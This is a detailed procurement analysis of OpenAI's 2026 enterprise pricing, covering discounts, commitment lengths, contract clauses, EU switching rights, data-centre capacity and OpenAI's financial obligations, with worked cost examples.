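A 15% discount looks less attractive when some customers get a larger one without any commitment. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI offers American federal, state, local and tribal governments half-price usage from October 2026 to the end of 2028, and waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month. The trade publication MeriTalk confirmed that there is no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. An agency whose usage would cost $10 million at list price would pay $5 million, or $2.5 million if its usage halved.

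The agreement covers ChatGPT. The General Services Administration, the federal agency that negotiated it, describes it as stable pricing and does not mention reserved capacity or assured access. A public body should take the half-price offer for staff use and consider Guaranteed Capacity only for API services that must not fail. Private companies can't get these terms, but the terms show how much OpenAI will concede to a customer it wants.

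Any company can get a discount by accepting slower responses. OpenAI's Batch service is half price. On its newest models, OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests if the customer will wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40% off if the customer will wait up to eight. A company that moved half its spending to the two-hour service would save 15% overall, as much as in the three-year example, with no risk of a shortfall. Moving 30% of its spending to Batch would save the same amount.

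Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to model providers, sometimes charge less than OpenAI. In August, OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Sol* listed the model at $2.50 and $15, half of OpenAI's price before the cut of 21 August. That price is consistent with paddo's report of a temporary half-price offer at two resellers, but it could also be for a slower class of service. In November, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared offers from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft and found none below $8 and $40. Processing in a chosen region cost 10% or 20% more. A buyer can take advantage of temporary discounts only if it hasn't already committed its spending to OpenAI.

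According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, OpenAI has let some large customers pay only when the model completes a task, such as handling a customer's support request, instead of paying for tokens. Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents in tokens and OpenAI charges 50 cents per resolved case (both figures are invented). Paying by outcome is then cheaper if the model resolves fewer than 40% of cases. Outcome pricing therefore suits a company that doubts the model will work, and it moves the risk of rising token use to OpenAI. The customer gives up the benefit of falling token prices unless it can renegotiate the fee.

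### The value of waiting

A company that wants a discount can also sign for one year at a time. If it renews at 15% off and fits each commitment to its use at the new prices, the flat-volume example costs

$8.5 million + $5.95 million + $4.17 million ≈ $18.6 million

The three-year commitment costs $25.5 million, or $6.9 million more. If prices don't change, annual renewals also cost $25.5 million. At the same discount rate, the longer contract is therefore cheaper than annual renewals only if prices rise or OpenAI withdraws the discount.

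If the company thinks that stable prices and a 30% yearly fall are equally likely, annual renewals would cost $22.1 million on average. A three-year contract for the same use would match that only at a discount of about 26.5%. The extra 11.5 percentage points over the one-year discount are the value of waiting to see what prices do. The buyer should ask for quotes for all three terms and compare the difference in discounts with its own estimate of this figure.

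Waiting also leaves the company free to change supplier, which had some value in 2026. OpenAI alone had four flagships between late April and mid-November: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The first three were replaced after about ten weeks on average. A commitment that covers new models lets the company move to each new OpenAI flagship, but it doesn't help when a rival's model is better.

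Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were so close that the leader depended on the date and the test. In September, OpenAI reported a record 74% for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 had reached 69.9%. By November, Willison found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, while OpenAI reported that it was 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam at a twentieth of the cost. A company that picked the best model for its work each quarter could easily have changed supplier during the year.

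In June, the research firm Forrester told businesses not to lock themselves into long-term contracts. Its report, *OpenAI's Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them*, warned that OpenAI could go the way of BlackBerry, which defined the smartphone and then lost the market. Forrester's analogy has no estimate behind it, but the expected loss is easy to calculate. If there is a 30% chance each year that the company moves all its work to a rival, its expected use of OpenAI at stable prices is $10 million, then $7 million, then $4.9 million. A 30% yearly fall in prices gives the same figures, so the expected loss is again $3.6 million. A company that faces both risks should expect to lose more.

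This overstates the loss for a company that would stay with OpenAI after paying for capacity, because it would miss out only on the rival's advantage, which may be small. Switching also takes work, since engineers have to rewrite prompts and test everything again, and a company that would never switch gives up little by signing.

### The best case for each term

One year suits a company that needs assured access now and expects its spending to hold steady or grow. The customer can reset the commitment after twelve months, which limits its exposure to falling prices. But a single 30% price cut halfway through the year would cancel the whole 15% discount, and Sol prices fell by twice that in 2026.

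A two-year commitment can make sense for a company planning a large launch in the second year. If prices fall 30% after the first year and volume stays flat, the company pays $17 million with or without the commitment. If the launch raises volume by 43%, the company uses the full commitment in both years and saves $3 million. A delayed launch could erase that saving, so the company should ask for a smaller commitment in the first year and a larger one in the second.

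For three years, the best purchase is a commitment well below current use. Suppose the company in the example commits $4.25 million a year, which covers half its starting use, and buys the rest at list price. If volume stays flat and prices fall 30% a year, it pays $19.75 million over the three years, compared with $21.9 million if it bought everything at list price. That saves about $2.2 million, whereas a commitment twice as large would lose $3.6 million. Even if prices fell by half every year, the smaller commitment would lose only $250,000. But OpenAI ties access to spending, so it may secure only half the capacity.

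Assured access can justify the larger commitment. Suppose each refused request costs the company 20 times the request's price, as in the earlier illustration. The full three-year commitment then recovers its $3.6 million loss if it prevents about 0.9% of the company's requests from being refused. If each refusal costs only twice the price, the commitment would have to prevent refusals of about 16% of requests, which is hardly plausible outside a severe shortage.

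A three-year contract is harder to justify against annual renewals, because a one-year contract also assures access while it lasts. The second and third years add protection only if OpenAI has sold out when the company wants to renew. To pay for itself, the three-year contract would have to prevent the refusal of 2.3% of requests in those two years if a sellout were certain, or 5.3% if the chance were 50%.

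A lasting shortage would probably keep prices up as well, so a three-year customer would benefit from both the discount and the protection. If capacity were plentiful, the customer would probably lose on both. But prices can also fall during a shortage, so a buyer who correctly predicts one can still overpay. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked capacity, and twelve days later it halved the price of Sol.

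## Settling the contract terms

OpenAI's standard terms give a committed customer little protection. The customer owes the full amount even if prices fall, OpenAI retires a model, or the customer's needs change. Most of the protection has to come from the order form, where the two sides set the price and length of a purchase, because it overrides the standard terms.

### OpenAI's standard terms

OpenAI sells to businesses under its Services Agreement. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. The clause numbers and rules in the table come from the earlier version of 1 May 2025.

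| Subject | Clause | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 6.1 | The customer cannot cancel a minimum commitment, and OpenAI does not refund fees, unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise |
| Early end | 11.3 | The customer owes the whole unpaid commitment at once, unless it ended the contract for cause |
| List prices | 6.6 | Changes take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them |
| Suspension | 8.2 | OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or to prevent a security emergency |
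| Damages | 14.1, 14.2 | With a few exceptions, neither side can claim lost profits, or more in total than the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Outside events | 16.9 | They excuse a failure to deliver but not a failure to pay |
| Resale | 3.1, 3.3 | The customer may not resell or lease access to its account, or sell API keys |

The numbering has probably not changed, since OpenAI used the same numbers in the version the US government approved on 30 April 2026. The substance also looks much the same, as ConductAtlas finds non-cancellable commitments, the same three grounds for suspension and the 12-month cap in the current version. But a buyer should check the exact wording, because ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) recorded changes to five sentences on 13 June.

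The damages clauses matter most to a customer that is paying for access. If OpenAI refuses a shop's requests on the shop's busiest afternoon, the shop can't claim the lost sales, even though it signed the contract to avoid losing them. The cap on damages is also low at the start of a contract. After the first month, a new customer paying $8.5 million a year in monthly instalments has paid about $700,000 and could claim no more than that.

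Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), prepaid credits expire after one year unless OpenAI specifies otherwise at purchase, and the customer can't transfer them or get a refund. The customer can use them only for the service for which OpenAI issued them, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment that covers any product. If OpenAI wants payment in advance, the order form should exclude the one-year expiry and the limit to one service.

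The documents also conflict about which one prevails. Clause 16.2 of the Services Agreement gives the order form precedence, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, provide that they override the customer's agreement. A signed order form probably still prevails, but a sentence in it confirming this can remove the doubt.

A promise in a salesperson's email is no substitute for a contract term, because clause 16.1 cancels earlier promises that are not in the agreement. The person who made the promise may also have left or changed roles. Parekh reports that the executive behind OpenAI's push into the enterprise market left in August and that OpenAI was reorganising its sales unit.

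### When the commitment runs out early

In October 2026, Parekh summarised a report by The Information on what happens when customers use up a commitment. Managers at three software firms that buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic said Anthropic was stricter. It ends its discount of about 15% as soon as a customer reaches its contract limit, and the customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more.

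OpenAI keeps the discount for the rest of the calendar month and one more month, then charges list price. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically keep it until the agreement ends, according to NPI Financial, a firm that helps large companies negotiate software deals.

Losing a 15% discount raises the bill by more than 15%, because the customer starts from the lower price. Use worth $1.00 at list price costs $0.85 with the discount, so the increase is

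1.00 ÷ 0.85 − 1 ≈ 18%

Suppose a company commits $8.5 million for a calendar year, which covers use worth $10 million at list price, but grows faster than expected and uses $16 million worth at a steady pace. It runs out in the middle of August. If it signs no new agreement, the remaining $6 million of use costs:

- $5.1 million if the discount continues, as at the large clouds
- $5.7 million under OpenAI's practice
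- $6 million under Anthropic's

Under OpenAI's practice, a customer that runs out on the first of a month keeps the discount for almost two months, while one that runs out on the last day keeps it for only one.

The Information's account is about ordinary spending commitments, and OpenAI may treat Guaranteed Capacity differently. The account also covers only the discount. A customer could keep its lower price through September and still lose its assured access in August, which would probably cost it more. A workable clause covers both:

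Once the customer has used up the year's commitment, OpenAI keeps the same discount and secured rate in place until the year ends.

Buyers had some bargaining power in the autumn. Licensing consultants said OpenAI discounted more aggressively than Anthropic. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, had moved most of that spending from Anthropic to OpenAI within six months.

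### Unused commitments

A customer that commits to more than it needs can't sell the surplus. It can let its subsidiaries use its account under clause 1.4, but it is liable for what they do. Under clause 2.2, it can also build OpenAI's models into its own product and sell that product.

ServiceNow, a large business software company, took the second route in January 2026 with a three-year deal. The deal includes a revenue commitment whose exact value depends on how many ServiceNow customers use the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). Other software companies could ask for a commitment that varies with their own customers' use, though few have as much to offer OpenAI in return.

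For most buyers, the best protection is the right to carry unused amounts over to the next year. It then matters whether OpenAI counts spending against the old balance or the new commitment first. Suppose a company has $1.5 million left from the first year and spends $8.5 million in the second, equal to that year's commitment. If OpenAI counts the old balance first, the company uses it up and carries $1.5 million of the new commitment into the third year. If OpenAI counts the new commitment first, the old $1.5 million may expire.

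Unspent commitment carries over, and OpenAI counts spending against the oldest balance first. After the final year, the customer has six months to spend what is left.

### Price cuts and eligible products

OpenAI charges the prices in the order form and uses its public price list only if there is no order form. With a fixed price per token, the customer wouldn't benefit from later price cuts, so the order form should instead tie the discount to the list price at the time of use.

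The discount applies to the list price on the day of use, including temporary offers, but increases in list price do not apply during the term.

This clause lowers the price per token but leaves the commitment unchanged, so a customer whose volume stays flat would still have a shortfall. It could ask for a second clause:

> If the list price of the customer's main model, or of the model that replaces it, falls by more than 20%, the commitment falls by half that percentage.

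After a 30% cut, an $8.5 million commitment would fall to about $7.2 million. OpenAI will probably resist, since it sells commitments partly for the predictable revenue. A customer that expects prices to keep falling could offer to accept a smaller discount in exchange.

The contract should also list what counts towards the commitment. OpenAI promises that customers can spend it on any product, but the two sides could still disagree about whether Batch, Fast mode, Reserved Tier and future products count. OpenAI's fees exclude tax, so tax probably doesn't count.

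> Fees for every OpenAI product, including those launched during the term, count at the invoiced amount before tax. Spending on one product does not reduce the rate secured on another.

### Other clouds and retired models

A company may want to move its OpenAI traffic to another cloud during the term, for example because the rest of its data is there. The available clouds could change within three years. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in April 2026, for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

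A customer that buys through a reseller signs its order form with the reseller, so it needs OpenAI's written agreement that its spending counts toward its commitment. It should also ask the cloud company to confirm the capacity, because OpenAI may not control that company's machines.

> Payments to the listed cloud companies for OpenAI's models count in full. On 30 days' notice, the customer may move its secured rate to any listed cloud that has confirmed the capacity.

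OpenAI may also retire a model that the customer depends on. Under clause 2.3, OpenAI has to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, which is too short to test a replacement. The clause also probably doesn't apply when OpenAI replaces a model with a better one, even if the new model gives an insurer different answers on the same claims.

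OpenAI gives six months' notice before it retires a model the customer uses. The customer then chooses a replacement, and OpenAI secures enough capacity on it to process the same number of requests per minute.

The clause refers to requests because a replacement model may need more tokens for the same work. A guarantee of the same number of tokens per minute could then cover fewer of the company's customers.

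### Remedies for refused requests

Refunding the price of a refused request would be worthless, since OpenAI doesn't charge for requests it refuses. A refusal can also add to the customer's costs, because the money stays unspent and may become part of a shortfall against the commitment. At a minimum, refused requests should count as spending toward the commitment.

A remedy has to be several times the price of the refused tokens to have any effect. Suppose OpenAI refuses 1.5 million tokens a minute of guaranteed traffic on GPT-6 Sol. At $2.80 per million tokens, the price of those tokens is $4.20 a minute, or $252 an hour. A credit of ten times the price would be $2,520 an hour. If each refusal costs the customer 20 times the price, as in the earlier illustration, the credit would cover half of the loss.

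For each minute in which OpenAI refuses requests within the secured rate, it reduces the commitment by ten times the price of those requests. If it refuses such requests for more than an hour in each of three months in a year, the customer may end the contract and owes nothing further.

The customer needs the right to leave because clause 11.2 lets it end the agreement for a serious breach only if OpenAI fails to fix the breach within 30 days. A shortage that recurs every Monday but ends the same evening might never meet that test.

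The customer also needs to check its invoices quickly, because OpenAI calculates the usage (clause 1.5) and the customer has 30 days from the invoice date to dispute it (clause 6.4). The contract should expressly allow the uncommitted test account described earlier, because clause 3.3 forbids customers to set up the service to avoid limits. The account sends only one request a minute, so it would hardly help the customer avoid a rate limit, and OpenAI would give up nothing by allowing it.

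### Leaving early

If a company commits to $8.5 million a year for three years and leaves after the first, clause 11.3 makes the remaining $17 million due immediately. The exception for customers that leave "for cause" may not cover a company that leaves under clause 2.3 because OpenAI has reduced the service. Read literally, clause 11.3 would also require the company to pay if OpenAI ended the agreement over a copyright claim. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, but with $17 million at stake, the customer should have the clause changed.

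OpenAI has agreed to softer terms for the US government. Under the April 2026 version of those terms, ending the contract early does not make unpaid commitments due immediately, and customers get a proportional refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service they have contracted for. OpenAI also gave up the right to suspend access merely because a customer has broken its policies. A private buyer has less bargaining power than the government, but it can ask for the same wording.

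If the customer leaves because OpenAI has broken the guarantee or reduced or withdrawn a service, the customer owes nothing for the remaining term and gets back any unused prepayment. Otherwise, the customer may leave after 12 months if it repays the discounts it has received.

In the example, repaying the first year's discount would cost $1.5 million instead of $17 million.

Automatic renewal can be just as expensive. Under the 2025 definitions, a contract that renews without a new order form runs for as long as the previous term, so a three-year commitment could renew for another three years and cost another $25.5 million. To prevent renewal, the customer has to give notice at least 30 days before the renewal date. ConductAtlas' *Thirty-day non-renewal notice requirement* (2026) records the same rule in the 2026 terms. The order form should rule out automatic renewal.

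### Restricted, delayed and withdrawn models

A customer who buys capacity still needs permission to use some models for certain purposes. For example, OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities because they can help an attacker as well as a company looking for weaknesses in its own software. Without this access, a security firm could commit $8.5 million, have ample capacity on Astra and still be unable to use it for its main work.

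The firm should get OpenAI's approval for that work before it signs, and should make the commitment conditional on keeping that approval. It also needs protection from suspension, because OpenAI defines a security emergency to include any use that could reasonably result in a security risk. The daily work of a firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them might fit that definition.

OpenAI approves the uses listed in the order form. If OpenAI withdraws its approval of a use and the customer has not broken the rules, the customer may reduce its commitment by the amount it planned to spend on that use.

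A model may also arrive late, or OpenAI may withdraw it because of a safety problem or a government order. The standard terms favour OpenAI in each case. A customer has no claim to an unreleased model, and if OpenAI first releases it as a preview, the *Service terms* exclude any promise that it will work without interruption. If a government blocks the model, clause 16.9 excuses OpenAI by listing "governmental action" among the events outside OpenAI's control. ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) confirms that customers must still pay under the current version of the terms.

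Most customers could spend the money on another OpenAI model instead. A company that signed for one particular model should tie part of the commitment to it:

> If a model named in the order form is late, restricted or withdrawn for any reason, the commitment falls by that model's planned share until the customer has access.

If the company had planned to spend 60% of its $8.5 million on Astra and lost access for three months, its commitment would fall by about $1.3 million. A reduction is better than a penalty because a large penalty, on top of the revenue OpenAI would lose anyway, would give it another reason to keep a dangerous model running.

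### Switching rights in the EU

Customers in the EU may have a legal way out of a commitment. Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act's switching rules have applied to "data processing services", which provide on-demand access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. *SaaS, IaaS & AIaaS* (Götz, 2026), a presentation from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, includes AI sold as an on-demand service in this category. Guaranteed Capacity probably qualifies too, because its customers share machines and use the same API as everyone else. Lighter rules apply to services built mainly for one customer, but a negotiated price doesn't make the API custom-built.

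A provider can require at most two months' notice of a switch. A transition period follows, usually 30 days but up to seven months in exceptional cases, according to Deloitte Legal. Under Article 25, as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, the contract ends once the switch is complete. A customer could therefore leave the contract in about three months.

Lawyers disagree about whether this overrides a fixed term. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) argues that customers can terminate whatever minimum period they agreed to. According to an article on the Danish legal site Jurainfo, customers have no general right to terminate, but the contract ends once they complete a switching procedure. The two views lead to much the same result for a company that is actually moving to a rival. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* leaves open a third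 possibility, that customers can only demand the transfer of their data, in which case the commitment would survive the switch.

A customer with a right to leave may still have to pay to do so, because the Data Act permits proportionate early termination penalties. The law firm Taylor Wessing says a departing customer could have to repay discounts and pay something for the remaining term, while Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) questions whether such charges are always proportionate. In the example, repaying $1.5 million in discounts after one year seems defensible. A demand for the full $17 million would remove any financial reason to switch, so a regulator would probably reject it.

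Clause 6.1 of OpenAI's terms allows for this right because it makes commitments non-cancellable "except as required by law". A buyer should still check the order form for a termination fee. Under Oracle's *EU Data Act Addendum*, for example, customers can switch on two months' notice, but any termination fee in the order takes precedence over the addendum.

From 12 January 2027, covered providers can no longer charge for the switching process, including transferring data out of their systems. Customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). The ban will save most OpenAI customers little, because their main cost of switching is rewriting prompts and testing another company's model.

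The law on penalties may soon become clearer. EU governments agreed their position on a set of amendments on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The compromise text that Greenberg Traurig analysed would expressly allow proportionate penalties in fixed-term contracts. It would also exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025, but not those for Guaranteed Capacity, which OpenAI began selling eight months later. Until the amendments pass or a court rules, a European buyer would be much safer negotiating a fixed exit fee than relying on a disputed right to leave.

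## Checking OpenAI's supply and accounts

If OpenAI runs short of machines or money, even a well-drafted contract can only compensate the customer. To judge that risk, a buyer can find out a fair amount about OpenAI's data centres and its debts to suppliers. OpenAI still has not published how much its customers have committed, although Anthropic has published the equivalent figure.

### Running, under construction, contracted and announced

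AI companies usually state capacity in gigawatts (GW) or megawatts (MW) of electrical power, where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Headlines often count planned data centres together with running ones, but only the running ones can process customers' requests.

Quartz reported that OpenAI told investors it had 1.9 GW of compute in 2025, three times as much as the year before. OpenAI gave the figure in a memo arguing that it was ahead of Anthropic, which it put at 1.4 GW, so it had a reason to count its own capacity generously.

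The clearest growth since then is at Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The research group Epoch AI estimates each site's capacity from satellite images, company disclosures and other records. In April 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* put Abilene at 0.3 GW. By 1 November, its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the site at 0.824 GW. If the two estimates are comparable, Abilene added about half a gigawatt in six months, more than a quarter of OpenAI's total capacity in 2025.

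The April survey covered seven Stargate sites in the US and projected more than 9 GW by 2029. Only Abilene was operating. Two other Texas sites still had no power online in early July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. The table compares Abilene today with what Epoch AI expects at the other two. It gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

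| Site | Status | Power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | H100-equivalents per MW | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Running | 824 MW | 1.02 million | $31.2 billion | 1,240 | $30,600 |
| Shackelford | Under construction | 1,400 MW | 3.62 million | $53.0 billion | 2,590 | $14,600 |
| Milam | Under construction | 857 MW | 2.50 million | $32.5 billion | 2,910 | $13,000 |

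A megawatt at the newer sites should provide more than twice as much computing power as one at Abilene, so the supply of computing power will grow faster than capacity measured in gigawatts. Each unit of computing power should also cost less than half as much to install, which is another reason to expect lower token prices by the third year of a commitment.

OpenAI has far more capacity under contract than running. In July 2025, Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW, worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to Converge Digest's *openai oracle softbank unveil 5 new stargate ai data center sites*. The table already includes some of that, because Shackelford is one of the Oracle sites. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company, about five times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center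 campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

A smaller deal from November has clearer dates. TensorWave, a cloud company that runs only AMD chips, will supply OpenAI with 457 MW for six years, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026). TensorWave expects to switch on the first part in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, and no other customer will share the machines. The 457 MW equals about a quarter of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, but it will arrive too late to help customers whose requests OpenAI refuses this winter.

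OpenAI's own milestones mostly concern contracts. A little over a year after launching Stargate, it said it had passed its goal to "secure" 10 GW in the US by 2029 and had added more than 3 GW in 90 days, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem* (2026). OpenAI must have been counting signed deals, since Epoch AI found only 0.3 GW running across all US Stargate sites that April.

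OpenAI can also cancel capacity it has announced. In September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced a 600 MW expansion near Abilene. Six months later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), OpenAI cancelled plans to expand there with Crusoe, the site's developer. These plans were probably for the same expansion. Microsoft later took the capacity. A buyer should therefore ask OpenAI's sales staff which running sites will serve its requests on the day the contract starts, and treat any other capacity as a forecast.

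### Delays, outages and politics

Crusoe built the first two buildings at Abilene in record time, but the next two fell behind. Their building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date, but neither was online in June. The November estimate of 824 MW suggests much of the missing capacity came online within a few months. A customer could tolerate a delay that long in a three-year contract, but it could take up a third of a one-year contract.

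Abilene also went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. The same failure would matter more now. Abilene makes up about a third of OpenAI's capacity if OpenAI still has everything it ran in 2025 and has added only the half gigawatt there. The share is lower if other sites have grown too, and OpenAI may use Abilene mainly to train models. Still, a buyer could reasonably ask whether OpenAI can meet the guaranteed rate with its largest site down.

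New data centres may become harder to build. Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 after campaigning for curbs on data-centre construction, and that voters approved dozens of local limits. Within days of the election, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027. This is weak evidence of a cut, because Radar Digital is a minor outlet and its report gives no new figure.

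OpenAI responded to the election by promising to reduce its data centres' power draw when demand on the grid is especially high, which could affect customers more directly. On a hot weekday afternoon, that could coincide with business customers' busiest hours. OpenAI can probably delay training and Batch jobs then, but the contract should make clear that a voluntary power cut doesn't excuse OpenAI from the guarantee.

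### What OpenAI owes and what customers owe OpenAI

OpenAI rents most of its compute, and its suppliers want multi-year commitments. Oracle's deal is for five years and TensorWave's is for six. Pay-as-you-go customers can stop sending requests at any time. If demand falls, OpenAI loses the revenue but still owes for the machines.

A price cut has a similar effect, because suppliers don't lower their bills when OpenAI lowers the price of a token. Anthropic has the same problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue.

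Guaranteed Capacity moves part of this risk to customers and lets OpenAI plan its own purchases around their promised spending. Planning ahead can save money. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely for that reason. If OpenAI faces similar prices, knowing its customers' needs a year ahead could save it enough to cover much of the discount it gives them.

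But the offer can cover only a small part of OpenAI's purchase commitments. These totaled about $665 billion on 31 March 2026, mostly for compute, according to The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. OpenAI's enterprise revenue was running at roughly $9.6 billion a year around that time. If every enterprise customer had signed for three years at its current spending, the total would have been about $29 billion, or 4% of the commitments.

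The $665 billion does not appear on OpenAI's balance sheet, which showed no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. This is ordinary accounting, though The Next Web finds it suspicious. A company does not normally record a debt for a service that its supplier has yet to provide. Because the balance sheet leaves out such commitments, an investor would also read the notes to the accounts to look for when the payments fall due.

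Those dates matter more than the total. OpenAI would owe about $140 billion a year if the whole $665 billion fell due evenly by the end of 2030, or $67 billion a year if it were spread over ten years. The company has to grow enormously in either case, since its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, according to *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026).

OpenAI has also told investors that it aims to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030. This is a spending plan that OpenAI can change, and it may include purchases not yet under contract. The $665 billion is what OpenAI had already promised to buy, including some things other than compute, and it can reduce that amount only as far as its contracts or suppliers allow. Adding the two figures would count much of the same compute twice. Since OpenAI had promised to buy more than it plans to spend by 2030, some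 of the payments probably fall due after that.

OpenAI's spending plan has already changed once. In autumn 2025, people commonly cited about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments. By February 2026, Rolfes writes, the figure was about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, alongside a revenue target of more than $280 billion. Part of the drop may be because the newer figure covers a shorter period. Even so, a customer should not treat a spending target as evidence that the machines will exist.

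### Missed targets and OpenAI's reply

Shortly before OpenAI launched Guaranteed Capacity, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its own targets for revenue and user growth. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told colleagues that slower revenue growth could leave the company unable to honour future computing contracts. In a joint response, Friar and Altman said they agreed that OpenAI should get all the compute it could.

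According to Quartz's summary, the reply denies a disagreement between the two executives but does not address whether OpenAI can pay. Friar's reported caution also fits her view on when OpenAI should list on the stock market. Rolfes writes that Friar had favoured 2027 over 2026 since October 2025, partly because of the size of the spending commitments.

The missed targets are less alarming than they sound. According to Rolfes, OpenAI brought in more revenue and used less cash in 2025 than it had planned, so the missed targets must be other ones or from a later period. A company can also miss an ambitious growth target and still grow quickly.

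Cash is a better guide to whether OpenAI can keep a multi-year commitment. Rolfes reports that OpenAI expects to use up about $27 billion in cash in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. The $110 billion of investment that OpenAI announced in February would cover both years if investors pay all of it in time. For 2028, Rolfes estimates an outflow of about $110 billion, including OpenAI's own investments, which would require new funding.

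The risk therefore grows with the length of the contract. A customer that signs for one year at the end of 2026 has little reason to fear that OpenAI will run out of cash, but one that signs for three years depends on OpenAI raising a very large sum before the contract ends. OpenAI can probably raise it, since it had raised $181 billion in equity by July, though the customer gets no interest or shares for taking that risk.

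### How a $30 million commitment appears in the accounts

Suppose a customer commits $30 million over three years, with $10 million billed in advance at the start of each year. It cannot cancel, and it uses the service at a steady pace. OpenAI's accounts would divide the contract into three parts:

- Revenue is the value of the service the customer has already used.
- Deferred revenue is money OpenAI has billed for service the customer has not yet used. It is a liability, because OpenAI still owes the service.
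- Unbilled obligations are the later years' payments, which the customer has promised but OpenAI has not yet billed. They stay off the balance sheet.

Listed companies report the last two together as "remaining performance obligations". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) describes Anthropic's figure as deferred revenue plus amounts under non-cancelable arrangements that it has yet to record as revenue. The table follows the example, in millions of dollars.

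| Moment | Revenue to date | Deferred revenue | Unbilled obligations | Remaining performance obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, before the first invoice | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| First invoice | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| After three months | 2.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
| End of first year | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Second invoice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| End of second year | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Third invoice | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
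| End of third year | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying an invoice increases OpenAI's cash but not its revenue. The deferred revenue is also the amount the customer could lose. If OpenAI became insolvent just after the customer paid the first invoice, the customer would have paid $10 million for service it had not received, and would probably be one of many unsecured creditors. With monthly billing, it would never have more than about $830,000 at risk. A customer worried about OpenAI's finances in 2028 should ask for monthly billing before it asks for a larger discount.

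Suppose a customer uses only $7 million in the first year. If the contract lets the other $3 million carry over, that amount stays in deferred revenue. If the $3 million expires, OpenAI keeps the money and eventually records it as revenue, although it processed nothing in return. Under US accounting rules, a company that can predict the unused amount records it as revenue over the year, in proportion to the customer's use. Otherwise, it has to wait until the customer is no longer likely to use the money.

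The accounts may also help explain OpenAI's position in negotiations. If a customer can leave cheaply after 12 months, as the previous section recommends, OpenAI may be able to report only $10 million of obligations at signing instead of $30 million. Because OpenAI is preparing to sell shares, that difference could matter more to it than the small chance that the customer leaves.

### Whether prepayments inflate annualised revenue

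Ed Zitron, a writer and strong critic of the AI industry, has claimed that prepayments inflate AI companies' annualised revenue. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their cloud bills, replied that cloud companies book such payments as unearned revenue, also called deferred revenue.

AI companies typically calculate annualised revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. In the example, the customer uses about $830,000 of service in January, which correctly annualises to $10 million. If OpenAI instead counted the whole January invoice as that month's revenue, the customer would add $120 million to the annualised figure, 12 times too much, and Zitron's charge would be right.

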